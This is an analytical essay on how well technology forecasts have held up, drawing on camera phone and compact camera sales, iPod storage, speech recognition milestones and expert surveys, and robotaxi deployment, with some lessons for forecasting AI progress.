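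A survey by the research firm In-Stat, described in ecoustics' *Cell Phone Cameras Dont Get Much Use*, found that poor pictures, slow networks and awkward menus disappointed many new owners, and that fewer than a third shared picture messages with friends. The Photo Marketing Association, a trade group, surveyed nearly 6,000 American families in January 2006. TWICE reported that 35% owned a camera phone, up from 26% a year earlier, but that the proportion of owners who shared their pictures had fallen from 28% to 24%. Multiplying these percentages shows that families who shared phone pictures rose only from about 7% to 8% of all families, while ownership rose nine points.

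Not everyone was indifferent. In the 2004 survey of internet users, about 65% of owners used the camera regularly, and 27% of people without a camera phone were highly interested in getting one. Taking a picture was much easier than sending it. Still, anyone who judged these cameras by how many people had them would have greatly overestimated their quality. Blahnik and Schindelbeck, who work for the lens maker ZEISS, remember very few phones having cameras in 2005. The sales figures contradict them, but the mistake is easy to make about cameras that people rarely relied on.

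### The delayed fall of the compact camera

Camera phones outsold digital cameras by almost four to one in 2004, but digital camera sales kept growing. Manufacturers sold 68 million digital cameras in 2004 and shipped a record 121.5 million in 2010. Tomkins (2011), in *2010 global digicam sales set new record*, reports that CIPA, the Japanese camera makers' association, then forecast 131 million for 2011, but shipments fell by 4.9%. Compact camera shipments were 99.8 million, compared with a forecast of 115.5 million, according to Photoxels. An earthquake in Japan and floods in Thailand disrupted production that year, so the missed forecast may have looked like bad luck.

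Shipments then collapsed, from 43 million in 2014 to 7.9 million in 2023, according to PetaPixel's *Camera Shipments Increased for Consecutive Years for the First Time* (2026). Compacts fell the most, from 108.6 million in 2010 to 2.4 million in 2025, a drop of about 98%. Cameras with interchangeable lenses fell less, by a little under half to 7 million, because they still do things that phones can't. Sales have recovered slightly since 2023, and shipments for January to April 2026 were nearly 12% above the year before, according to PetaPixel's *Compact Camera Sales Are Still Booming Amid Growing Photo Industry* (2026).

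The logistic and Bass curves never turn downward, so neither could have forecast this fall in compact camera sales. The spread of camera phones didn't predict its timing either, since most phones sold already had a camera several years before compact sales peaked. The timing depended more on when phone pictures became good enough to replace those from a compact. Smartphones also made sharing pictures easy at about the same time, and the sales figures don't show how much each change contributed.

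### The iPod extrapolation

Brooks used the iPod to warn against extending exponential trends in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). While raising money for MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, he used to show sponsors how much music storage $400 would buy in an iPod: 10 gigabytes in 2002, 20 in 2003, 40 in 2004, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. He then asked what people would do with all that memory a few years later. The extrapolation to 2017 goes like this:

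- Storage grew 16-fold in five years. That is four doublings, or one every 15 months.
- Ten more years at that rate allow eight doublings, which multiply 160 gigabytes by 256 and give about 41,000 gigabytes.
- Brooks's own answer was 160,000 gigabytes, which assumes a doubling every year.
- The largest iPhone on sale in 2017 had 256 gigabytes.

The trend was therefore too high by a factor of 160 on the slower assumption and more than 600 on the faster one. At four megabytes a song, 41,000 gigabytes would hold about 78 years of music. Brooks explains that growth collapsed once an iPod could hold any reasonable person's music, apps, photos and videos.

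The comparison isn't quite fair, because the largest iPods stored music on hard disks, while iPhones use flash memory, which cost far more per gigabyte. Storage also started growing again, since what was enough in 2007 was only enough for the uses people had then. By 2021 some phones had 512 gigabytes, and people were taking about two trillion photos a year, five times as many as a decade earlier. They kept many of these on remote servers, so phones didn't have to meet all of the demand for storage.

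Phone cameras followed a similar course. Resolution rose from 0.3 MP in 2002 to about 12 MP in 2010, doubling every 18 months. Another ten years at that rate would have given about 1,200 MP, but in 2020 the standard phone picture was still about 12 MP.

### Physical limits, cost and having enough

A specification can stop rising because physics prevents it, because the next step costs too much, or because buyers already have enough, and all three look the same on a chart.

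Physics limited phone cameras through the thickness of the phone. Blahnik and Schindelbeck calculate that a case 7 to 10 millimetres thick leaves 5 or 6 for the lens, which in an ordinary design means a sensor about 6 millimetres from corner to corner. Twelve million pixels on that sensor are each 1.2 micrometres wide. Even a perfect lens blurs a point of light into a disc whose diameter is

2.44 × wavelength × f-number

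where a lower f-number means a wider lens opening. For green light, with a wavelength of 0.55 micrometres, and a typical f-number of 1.8, the disc is about 2.4 micrometres across, or two pixels. Smaller pixels would mostly record the same blur in finer pieces, and each would catch less light, which makes pictures grainier.

Manufacturers willing to use a larger sensor could raise the megapixel count further. According to Android Authority, Nokia sold 41 MP phones in 2012 and 2013, and Samsung's flagships went from 8 MP in 2011 to 16 MP in 2014. The physical limit applied only to the thin phones that most people wanted.

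Cost is a different kind of limit, because a better version is possible and improvement can resume if the price falls. In 2021 the cameras in a high-end phone cost the manufacturer between $20 and $80 and were often the phone's most expensive function, so manufacturers had to weigh the expense of adding more. The cost of flash memory probably limited phone storage in the same way.

Of the reasons camera specifications stop improving, having enough is the easiest to calculate, because it depends on human eyesight. At normal viewing distance, people can just make out details a tenth of a millimetre across. A large phone screen, 140 by 70 millimetres, therefore shows at most 1,400 by 700 distinguishable points, or about 1 MP, rising to 2 MP under ideal conditions. Nokia reached 2 MP in 2005. That is the closest thing to a date when phone cameras reached useful performance, though pixel counts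 don't measure graininess or colour. The extra pixels in a 12 MP picture help only if someone enlarges it.

Picture quality kept improving after the pixel count stopped rising. Manufacturers added optical stabilisation in 2012 and second rear cameras from 2016, and wrote software that merges several shots into one. Blahnik and Schindelbeck judged that by 2021 phones matched large professional cameras in many situations. Sensors with 48 or 108 MP have appeared since 2018, but they usually combine pixels in groups of four or nine into a 12 MP picture. A forecaster who measured phone cameras in megapixels would have seen stagnation in the decade when phones displaced compact cameras. A plateau in one measure of AI, such as the size of the largest model, would be equally weak evidence that AI systems had stopped improving.

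Evans claimed more broadly in 2017 that improvement in the smartphone as a whole was flattening. He said manufacturers had filled in the "white space" and solved the big problems, as they had earlier with cars, aircraft and PCs. He did not cite physics or cost, and his explanation is closest to buyers having enough. He expected cameras and graphics chips to keep improving substantially, and cameras did. He also described a slowdown in perceptible improvement, which depends on what users notice as well as on what engineers achieve. Naughton's inference from a stagnant iPhone to a stagnant AI holds only if one of these causes also applies to AI.

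### Which causes could hold for AI

The physical limits on phones have no direct counterpart in AI, because a model doesn't have to fit in a pocket and developers can build larger data centres. Developers will instead run into limits on chips and electricity, which may be a long way off. Brooks's other example, the doubling of components on a chip, approached a physical limit as the parts shrank, but only after fifty years and a gradual slowing.

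Cost is a more serious candidate. Training budgets can't outgrow the economy, although falling AI prices let developers get more from each dollar.

The best argument for an AI plateau is that models will become more expensive while buyers become satisfied with what they have. Brown, in *7 Ways People are Wrong About the Future of A.I*, an article about Brooks's essay, asks what happens if nobody needs a machine twice as advanced. Many tasks have a limit to how well they can be done. A transcript with no mistakes can't get better, and someone who wants help with a polite email may already be satisfied. If most paying customers reached that point, the rest might not spend enough to fund the next, more expensive model. Similarly, the photographers who still need a separate camera support a much smaller industry than in 2010.

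In research and skilled work, I think buyers are more likely to keep wanting better AI than to settle for what is good enough. The eye's fixed resolution limits the value of a sharper photo, but nothing similar limits the value of a better drug or a faster chip, and a company with a good design still wants a better one than its competitor's. The most demanding customers for AI include large firms and governments, which can spend far more than keen photographers. Where the answers are already good enough, buyers still gain if the same work gets cheaper. People also find uses for new abilities once they have them, as they did with storage.

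Strong demand doesn't guarantee progress, though. Travellers would still like to arrive sooner, yet airliners fly no faster than the jets of the 1960s. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it was expensive to run and only two airlines bought it. AI progress could also stall because of cost, even if people still want better AI.

Brooks drew a conclusion about AI from the iPod. He called the success of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, an isolated event, and said no law determined when the next such success would come. He also wrote that systems that could label a photo of people playing Frisbee had "no chance" of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Language models could answer such questions within a few years. He was right that a trend can end without warning, but the end of the iPod trend gave no evidence of when AI progress would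 slow.

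## Speech recognition: forecasts and outcomes

Since 1997, researchers have answered the same survey questions about when speech recognition, the conversion of speech into text by computer, will reach various milestones. Bill Gates and Ray Kurzweil made public predictions about it over the same period. Some of these forecasts were about what the software would be able to do, and others were about how many people would use it. Both kinds were often wrong, but for different reasons.

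### Surveys of speech researchers

In December 1997 the speech scientist Roger Moore gave researchers at a workshop in Santa Barbara twelve statements and asked them to write down the year in which each would come true, or an X for "never". Moore (2005) recalls in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* that it had been an exciting year for the field. That April, Dragon NaturallySpeaking had become the first commercial program to take dictation in continuous speech, without a pause after each word. But the answers were so discouraging that the participants agreed not to publish them, because they were worried about their funders.

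Moore repeated the survey every six years, later with Ricard Marxer, and added statements until there were thirty. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) reports all five rounds. The latest was in 2021 and the next is due in 2027. The table gives the median answers for some statements, with "never" counted as later than any date.

| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
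|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over half of new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
| Voice recognition is common at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
| People normally book flights by talking to a machine on the phone | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
| Software transcribes as accurately as the average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
| A caller can chat to a machine for ten minutes without noticing | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |
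| People create most text by dictation | not asked | 2100 | never | 2050 | 2050 |
| **Median for the first twelve statements** | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |
| **"Never" answers to the first twelve** | 17% | 22% | 28% | 17% | 2% |
| **Respondents** | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |

In the twelve years from 1997 to 2009, the median date for the original statements slipped by eighteen years. One respondent in 1997 anticipated this, answering every question with "in 10 years" and adding that this had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25.

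The median date then moved closer, from 19 years away in 2009 to ten in 2015 and nine in 2021. Hardly anyone still answered "never" in 2021. That last round is weak evidence because only 21 people replied, so each person accounts for almost five percentage points. In the first two rounds, a little under half of attendees filled in the form.

The trend also depends on whether one uses means or medians. Moore's first report used means, which were 2056 for the 1997 survey and 2055 for the 2003 survey, and he concluded that researchers had become neither more optimistic nor more pessimistic. The medians of the same answers moved ten years later. One respondent in 2003 predicted that speech research would no longer be needed in the year 10,000, and a few answers like that can distort a mean.

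The wording of the statements is also ambiguous. Microsoft included speech recognition in Windows Vista, launched in January 2007, so most new PCs probably had dictation by 2008. Yet in 2009 the researchers expected this to happen in 2015. Perhaps they discounted the software because nobody used it, or hadn't noticed it. In the 1997 discussion, many had firmly believed that most PCs would come with dictation but wondered how many people would choose to use it.

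### Gates and Kurzweil

In January 1987 Bill Gates told OMNI magazine that the world of 2007 would have highly advanced voice recognition, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *1987 Predictions From Bill Gates*. In his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*, quoted in Elon University's database of predictions, he wrote that computers would be able to decipher an arbitrary sentence within ten years. By 2005 the blogger Matthew Thomas had collected Gates's forecasts since 1997 of when speech recognition would become mainstream. *See BillG follow the DRY Principle* (Tilkov 2005) reproduces Thomas's summary, which has 18 entries running from 2001 to 2015.

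Critics sometimes exaggerated these forecasts. Techdirt's *Bill Gates Still Believes Speech Will Replace Keyboards* (2008) quotes Gates's October 1997 prediction that speech would be "a standard part of the interface" within ten years. As one of Techdirt's readers pointed out, he was describing speech alongside the keyboard and mouse. Microsoft's *Bill Gates on Speech Recognition* reproduces an interview in which he also conceded that the software had not yet reached the "magic threshold" of being better than the keyboard.

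In February 2008, Gates told an audience at Carnegie Mellon University that Microsoft expected people to make more internet searches by speech than by typing within five years. Moore recorded the prediction in his online timeline of the field, *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*. The analyst Ri Pierce-Grove disagreed with Gates in Speech Technology's *Bill Opens the Gates for Speech*. Her forecast, which has held up well, was that the keyboard and mouse had too many advantages to disappear and that speech would appeal most on mobile devices.

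In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictation, using software far more accurate than human transcribers. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he rated this prediction "partially correct". He admitted that most text was not dictated, but pointed out that a dictation app had become one of the most popular free iPhone apps in December 2009. Overall, he rated 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 (86%) as correct or essentially correct.

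Others scored Kurzweil lower. In *Kurzweil's predictions*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong counted 63 paragraphs of predictions in the same chapter and picked ten at random. He marked the dictation paragraph false. He couldn't find figures on how much text people dictated, but a US government assessment had found the software far less accurate than human transcribers. Volunteers then scored the predictions more fully in *Assessing Kurzweil*, and one commenter summed up the result as slightly under a third true, a third plainly false and the rest in between. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, Armstrong considered this pretty good for ten-year forecasts.

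Even the number of Kurzweil's predictions is unsettled. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* cites his self-assessment of 108 predictions and calls the scoring "difficult and contentious". Percentages like these are weak evidence of forecasting skill, because a forecaster can raise them by adding safe predictions. The dictation forecast is easier to judge because it made a clear claim, that most text would be dictated, and that claim was false.

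### How accurate the software became

Engineers measure speech recognition by word error rate. They compare the software's transcript with a correct one and count the words that it got wrong, left out or added:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words actually spoken

If someone says "the meeting starts at nine on Tuesday" and the software writes "so the meeting starts at five Tuesday", it has added "so", replaced "nine" with "five" and dropped "on". That is three errors in seven words, or 43%. Only the wrong time would make someone miss the meeting, but all three errors count equally. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words.

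The best-known speech recognition test is Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations between American strangers on assigned topics. Progress seemed to have stopped in the 2000s. Econlib (2010) quotes the writer Robert Fortner, who said that accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001" without reaching human levels. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve in 2010 would probably have reached the same conclusion.

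The plateau ended the next year. In August 2011 Microsoft researchers reported a word error rate of 18.5% on Switchboard using deep neural networks, a third lower than older methods achieved, implying a previous rate of about 27%. By Moore's account, Google and IBM announced error rates of 8% on conversational speech in May 2015. That July Li Deng, a leading Microsoft researcher, said that all the easy gains in deep learning had been made. Error rates fell by about another third over the next two years.

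Speech researchers hadn't expected their methods to change so much. For decades, most systems relied on hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a chain of probable sounds, and n-grams, counts of which words tend to follow each other. In 2003, 41% of those surveyed said that most systems would never completely abandon hidden Markov models, and 47% said the same of n-grams. In 2021, no respondent said either. The researchers' forecasts were most pessimistic in 2009, two years before the breakthrough. They may have been extending the plateau into the future, much as others extend growth.

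In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its system made errors on 5.9% of words in Switchboard, the same as professional transcribers. IBM reached 5.5% in March 2017, but remeasured human performance at 5.1%. Microsoft matched that figure in August 2017 and claimed parity a second time.

There are good reasons to doubt that this was human-level speech recognition. IBM's result showed that the human score depended on how carefully the transcribers worked. The systems had also trained on other conversations by most of the same speakers, and Switchboard contains only one kind of speech. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from five large companies on interviews with Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, both far above 5%. Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, had said in January 2016 that speech recognition was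 close to parity but that "understanding is a different story".

The researchers who answered Moore's survey in 2021 still expected human-level transcription in 2030. Parity on Switchboard was a real milestone, fairly dated to 2016 or 2017, but it came well before systems could handle everyone's speech.

Accuracy has improved more broadly since then. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a free system covering nearly a hundred languages. By 2025, the best downloadable models averaged error rates under 6% on a mix of English lectures, meetings and business calls. Error rates are still much higher when people talk over each other and in languages with few recordings to train on.

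Voice systems have also become better at conversation. *Talking with Robots* (2019) described a large gap between the formulaic exchanges that voice systems could manage and ordinary human conversation. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from separate models for each speech task to general ones, often built by joining a speech encoder to a text language model. In 2026 people can have open-ended spoken conversations with leading chatbots. Researchers in three consecutive surveys predicted the ten-minute phone chat for 2050, which now looks decades too late.

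### How many people talk to computers

Dictation software became cheap long before it worked well, so price can't explain why so few people used it. In April 1997 a magazine tested a version of Dragon Dictate that cost £575, and by May 1999 Moore had seen Dragon Dictate in a London shop for £9.99.

Speed and accuracy partly explain why most people kept typing. A 2004 study in a rehabilitation journal suggested that a typical user dictated about 16 words a minute, so anyone who typed faster had little to gain. Even at 99% accuracy, a 500-word letter contains five mistakes to find and correct. But by 2016, Stanford researchers had found speech recognition faster than typing on a phone, and most people still typed. One reason, which Techdirt had given in 2008, was that an office full of people talking to their computers would be noisy and lack privacy. In a 2016 survey, only 3% of iPhone owners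 said they were comfortable using Siri in public.

Siri, which Apple built into the iPhone 4S in October 2011, brought speech recognition to many more people because it came with a phone they were buying anyway. Phone cameras had spread the same way. In *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, Moore, Li and Liao (2016) say that Siri finally made speech "mainstream", meaning that ordinary people now had an informed opinion about it. Pew found in 2017 that 46% of American adults used a voice assistant, mostly on their phones. Using an assistant can mean setting a timer once a week, so the figure is weak evidence of whether speech was displacing typing.

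Amazon unveiled the Echo, the first popular smart speaker, in November 2014 and put it on general sale in June 2015. Edison Research found that 7% of Americans aged 12 and over owned a smart speaker in early 2017, 18% a year later and about 35% in 2022. Ownership has stayed near a third since. Owners mostly asked for music, the weather and timers, and a household that wanted none of these had little reason to buy a speaker. ChatGPT has had a voice mode since 2023, but typing is still the default.

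| | First demonstration | Human-level performance | On general sale | Use by 10% | Use by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation of continuous speech | 1988 (SPHINX, a research system) | 2016 to 2017, on Switchboard only | April 1997 | no reliable figure | not reached |
| Voice assistant on a phone | 2010 (Siri as a separate app) | no agreed test | October 2011 | before 2017 | soon after 2017 |
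| Smart speaker | November 2014 | no agreed test | June 2015 | 2017 | not reached |

The first line could start much earlier, in 1952, when Bell Labs had a machine that recognised spoken digits. Counting from then, speech recognition took about 65 years to match human transcribers on Switchboard.

People's use of dictation software also helped to improve it. According to Scientific American, Nuance, the company behind Dragon, gave away an iPhone dictation app and kept millions of speech samples from it, which it used to test its algorithms. So customers can improve a system by supplying data as well as money. This takes many recordings but not a large share of the population, and dictation became accurate while most people weren't using it.

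### Late capability or lack of interest

Usage after the software was ready helps show whether people had avoided it because it was weak or because they didn't want to use it. If usage rose quickly, weak software had been holding it back. If usage stayed low, the forecast would have failed even if the software had arrived on time.

| Forecast | Date given | What happened | Main cause of the miss |
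|---|---|---|---|
| People create most text by dictation (Kurzweil, 1999) | 2009 | Recognition was good by about 2016, and people still type most of what they write | Lack of interest, though the software was late too |
| More searches by speech than typing (Gates, 2008) | 2013 | Typing still leads | Lack of interest |
| People normally book flights by voice (researchers, 1997) | 2007 | Travellers booked on websites | A better alternative |
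| Phones translate calls between languages (Kurzweil) | 2000s | Skype offered this for a few languages in December 2014 | Late software |
| Software matches human transcribers (researchers, 2009) | 2035 | Parity on Switchboard by 2017 | Software earlier than expected |

The flight-booking forecast is the clearest case of people choosing an alternative to speech technology. Its median date moved from 2007 to 2032 over four surveys, and by 2015, 41% of researchers said it would never happen, even as they became more confident about the technology itself. Moore and Marxer (2016) report in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* that respondents found websites more user-friendly for booking. Many also commented that speech technology might work and still go unused because other interfaces performed better or gave more privacy.

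Automatic meeting transcripts became a routine feature of video-call software within a few years of the Switchboard results, so poor accuracy had probably been the obstacle for transcripts, unlike for dictation. Dictating an email means giving up the keyboard, whereas people can get a meeting transcript without changing how they speak.

Researchers and enthusiasts made opposite mistakes. Kurzweil's forecast for translated phone calls was about five years early. The researchers surveyed in 2003 gave a median of 2030, and those surveyed in 2009 gave 2040, but Skype's service arrived only five years after the 2009 survey. Kurzweil therefore came closer on capability, but the researchers did much better on dictation. In 2003 their median date for most text being dictated was 2100, and almost half said it would never happen. They knew the software and its users well, but they didn't foresee how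 much a new method would improve the software.

### Would a gadget curve have done better?

The home computer, mobile phone, internet and smartphone took about 13 years on average to reach half of Americans. A forecaster who applied that average to dictation software, counting from the release of Dragon NaturallySpeaking in April 1997, would have predicted that half of Americans would use dictation by 2010. Nobody had these figures in 1997, but even with them the forecast would have been wrong. Its date is almost the same as Kurzweil's for most text being dictated, and it fails for the same reason. The researchers' scepticism was far more accurate.

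The gadget adoption curve gives no date for when software will match a human transcriber. In 1997, researchers predicted 2020, three or four years after the claims of parity on Switchboard, which is a good forecast if Switchboard is the test. By that test, later forecasts were worse, with researchers predicting 2030 in 2003 and 2035 in 2009, so expert forecasts can become less accurate as the date approaches.

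When Siri arrived in 2011, the same method would have forecast that half of Americans would use a voice assistant 15 years later, in 2026. By 2017, 46% already did. A better forecast would have started from phone adoption, because the assistant came with the phone. The researchers had taken this approach in 2009, and their forecast that all mobile devices would have speech recognition by 2019 was nearly right.

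Smart speakers are a test of the more promising rule, that adoption takes about five years to rise from 10% to half. They passed 10% in 2017, so the rule predicted that half of Americans would own one by about 2022, but ownership stopped at about a third. Two years after general sale, smart speakers and iPhone-era smartphones had each reached roughly a tenth of Americans, and nothing in those early figures indicated that only smartphones would reach nearly everybody.

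## Self-driving cars: forecasts and outcomes

Speech software matched human transcribers on one test while most people kept typing. Driverless cars had nearly the opposite problem, because for decades they couldn't drive well enough, even though many people wanted one and companies had the money to build them.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which many new cars offer, the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. A Level 4 car does all the driving without supervision, but only in certain places and conditions. A Level 5 car could drive wherever a person can, and nobody has built one. Forecasters often didn't say which level they meant, so people still argue about who was right.

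### From Munich to Phoenix

Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the German armed forces' university in Munich, developed the car in the talk that Brooks attended in 1987. His van drove itself along an empty stretch of motorway at up to 96 kilometres an hour. In 1995 his team sent a Mercedes from Munich to Denmark and back, with the computer in control for about 95% of the distance.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, then ran three contests. In March 2004 it offered $1 million for crossing 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant travelled just over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course, and Stanford's won. In November 2007 six teams completed 60 miles of mock city streets among other moving cars, and Carnegie Mellon won.

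Google hired several of the contestants and began its own project in 2009. By late 2010 its cars had completed ten routes of 100 miles each in California without the driver taking over. The project, later named Waymo, did not open a driverless service to the public until a decade later, in Phoenix.

### Forecasts from 2012 to 2017

Most of the famous forecasts date from the middle of that decade, when the demonstrations already looked convincing.

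| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can ride in self-driving cars | 2017 | Waymo's public driverless rides began in 2020 |
| Nissan, 2013 | Several self-driving models on sale | 2020 | Nissan sold only driver assistance |
| Chris Urmson, Google, 2015 | His son will never need a driving licence | 2019 | No driverless car was on sale |
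| BMW, 2016 | A fully automated car in production | 2021 | Its 2021 model needed an attentive driver |
| Ford, 2016 | Mass-produced taxis with no steering wheel | 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Almost none were |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip |
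| General Motors, 2017 | Robotaxis in big cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened in San Francisco in 2022 and closed in 2024 |

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) charts twenty forecasts by executives about self-driving cars. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none of those had come true by then, even late.

How far off the forecasts were depends on what the forecasters promised. Brin and General Motors were about three years too early if a taxi service confined to part of a city counts. Forecasts that cars able to drive themselves anywhere would be on sale have still not come true.

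Urmson, who led Google's project, was much more accurate in his second forecast, made after he had seen how slowly the last problems were being solved. In 2019 he expected hundreds or maybe thousands of self-driving vehicles on the road within five years, and by 2024 Waymo alone had hundreds. The World Economic Forum (2025) also concluded that deployment forecasts had tended to be too optimistic. *Realistic Timing Estimates for Automated Vehicle Implementation*, a report from the US Transportation Research Board, found that most of the literature assumes automated vehicles will become dominant, with little research to support it.

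### Litman's forecast from older car features

Todd Litman, a transport planner at the Victoria Transport Policy Institute in Canada, has forecast slow adoption of self-driving cars for more than a decade. In *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, Litman (2026) criticizes optimists for basing their forecasts on digital cameras, smartphones and personal computers. Cars cost more, last longer, face stricter rules and are more dangerous when they fail. He bases his own forecasts on the adoption of earlier car features.

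| Feature | Years from first sale to saturation | Share reached |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic gearbox | 50 | 90% of new cars in North America, 50% worldwide |
| Airbag | 25 | 100%, because US law required it |
| Hybrid engine | over 25 | about 4% so far |
| Navigation system | over 30 | probably over 80% |
| Subscription services such as remote unlocking | 15 | 5% to 10% |
| Electric car | over 100 | expected to pass 80% |

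He assumes that Level 5 cars go on sale in the late 2020s at a high price. He also assumes that the price premium shrinks over several decades, as it did for gearboxes and navigation systems, and that more people buy the cars as it does. He forecasts that half of new cars will be autonomous by about 2045 at the earliest and, because old cars stay on the road, half of all cars by 2060. His decade-by-decade table shows slower adoption than this headline forecast, with autonomous cars making up 20% to 40% of new sales in the 2040s and 40% to 60% in the 2050s.

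The step about old cars is the strongest. Americans own roughly 290 million vehicles and buy about 16 million new ones a year. If every new car were driverless starting tomorrow, half the fleet would still need human drivers nine years later. Smartphone adoption has no comparable delay, because people replace their phones every few years.

The step about prices is weaker, because the features in Litman's table took from 15 years to more than a century and ended up in 4% to 100% of cars, so almost any forecast would fit. The assumption about Level 5 isn't based on the older features. Litman writes that reliable Level 5 operation may be five years away or may take another 25, and that twenty-year gap in the starting date should carry through to 2045 and 2060.

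Litman's dates have at least been steady, whereas speech researchers' dates slipped by eighteen years over a shorter period. Mobility Lab's *Fully Driverless Cars Will Be Ready in 2060, Report Finds* (2015) describes an early edition of his report, which put saturation, at prices middle-income families could afford, around 2060 or later. *Mise en œuvre des véhicules automatisés* (Litman, 2022), a French translation of a later edition, puts the main benefits in the 2040s to 2060s, and he still expects them then.

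Litman's dates for widespread use of self-driving cars have not yet arrived, so little of his forecast can be checked. He predicted that autonomous cars would make up about 0% of sales, fleet and travel in the 2020s, which is right so far. Even in California, their largest market, Waymo's cars drove 33 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, roughly one in every 2,500 miles driven there. The think tank RethinkX, one of the optimists Litman criticises, forecast in 2017 that driverless fleets could provide 95% of American passenger miles by 2030, and his forecast will prove much more accurate.

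Litman also expected taxis to be among the first vehicles to automate, and they were. But a taxi service can grow without any household replacing its car, and one robotaxi can do the work of several private cars, so the spread of gearboxes and airbags is a poor guide to the growth of robotaxi services. In 2015 Litman explained full automation as a car that could take your ten-year-old to Grandma's house. Waymo now lets 13- to 17-year-olds ride alone across 50 square miles of Nashville if they link their account to a parent's. Within that area, the service does most of what he described, though not for a ten-year-old.

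### Brooks's "no earlier than" dates

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given date, so a prediction counts as correct if the event happens later or never. This format favours a pessimist, but the predictions were still a real test in 2018, when executives were promising most of the listed events within three or four years.

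| Prediction | No earlier than | Brooks's verdict | Verdict if remote staff are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours | 2021 | Correct | Wrong by a few months, if the Phoenix suburbs count |
| The same in ten major cities | 2025 | Correct | Correct: Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Correct, called early | Very probably correct |
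| Taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major city | 2032 | Looks early, but not what people expected | Wrong by about eight years |
| Taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Open | Open |

The verdicts on these forecasts depend on the human help behind the cars. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-2026 post by Brooks, describes three groups of people who provide it: agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn the other way, and gig workers who shut doors left open. In 2018 "driverless" meant a car that needed none of this help. Brooks uses "hemming and hawing" for cases that look like success but aren't what people were promised.

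His objection has some force, but other specialists don't accept the definition. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, classes Waymo's cars as Level 4. Brooks says Waymo delivers less than was promised for Level 4. SAE's definitions distinguish remote driving, in which a person steers the car from elsewhere, from remote assistance, in which a person only advises the car.

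Remote staff also seem to help less often than he thought. He wrote that they were believed to step in every few miles. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), a newsletter analysis of state regulators' data, gives 4.9 remote assistance stops per thousand miles, or about one every 200 miles. That count may leave out help given to a moving car, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is very large.

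In mid-2026 Brooks relaxed his definition and let services with remote staff count towards the 50-city prediction. He didn't apply the relaxed definition to his prediction for 2032. Doing so would change that prediction from a success to a clear failure. The scoring should use one definition throughout. Under the strict one, he has been right about everything to do with taxis so far. Under the relaxed one, he was right about how slowly the service would spread between cities but much too pessimistic about when it would work well in one of them.

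His reasoning about the 50 cities is also already out of date. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026 and doubted it could then grow fivefold in a single year. Waymo had reached 15 cities by late October, so it would need to grow a little more than threefold to reach 50, about as much as it grew in 2026. But its published plans name only 15 more American cities, which would bring it to 30, so his date still looks safe.

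### Robotaxis in late 2026

*Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo gave more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas in February. At the time, it planned to enter more than 20 additional cities during the year, including London and Tokyo. It will almost certainly miss that target, but it has still grown fast. In September it began letting people in Denver, San Diego and Tampa ride, after tens of thousands had signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). On 14 October it opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to everyone (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Later that month it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Denver is a notable addition because in January Brooks knew of no promise from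 Waymo to serve any city with heavy snow, and the first winter there will test how well the service copes with it.

*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) notes that Waymo does not disclose its current fleet size. Estimates based on its public statements put the fleet at about 1,800 cars in August 2025. That December, Waymo issued a software recall covering about 3,000 cars after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses.

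The best recent figures on rides come from California, where companies must report them. Waymo gave 1.53 million rides there in September 2026, about 357,000 a week and 50% more than a year earlier.

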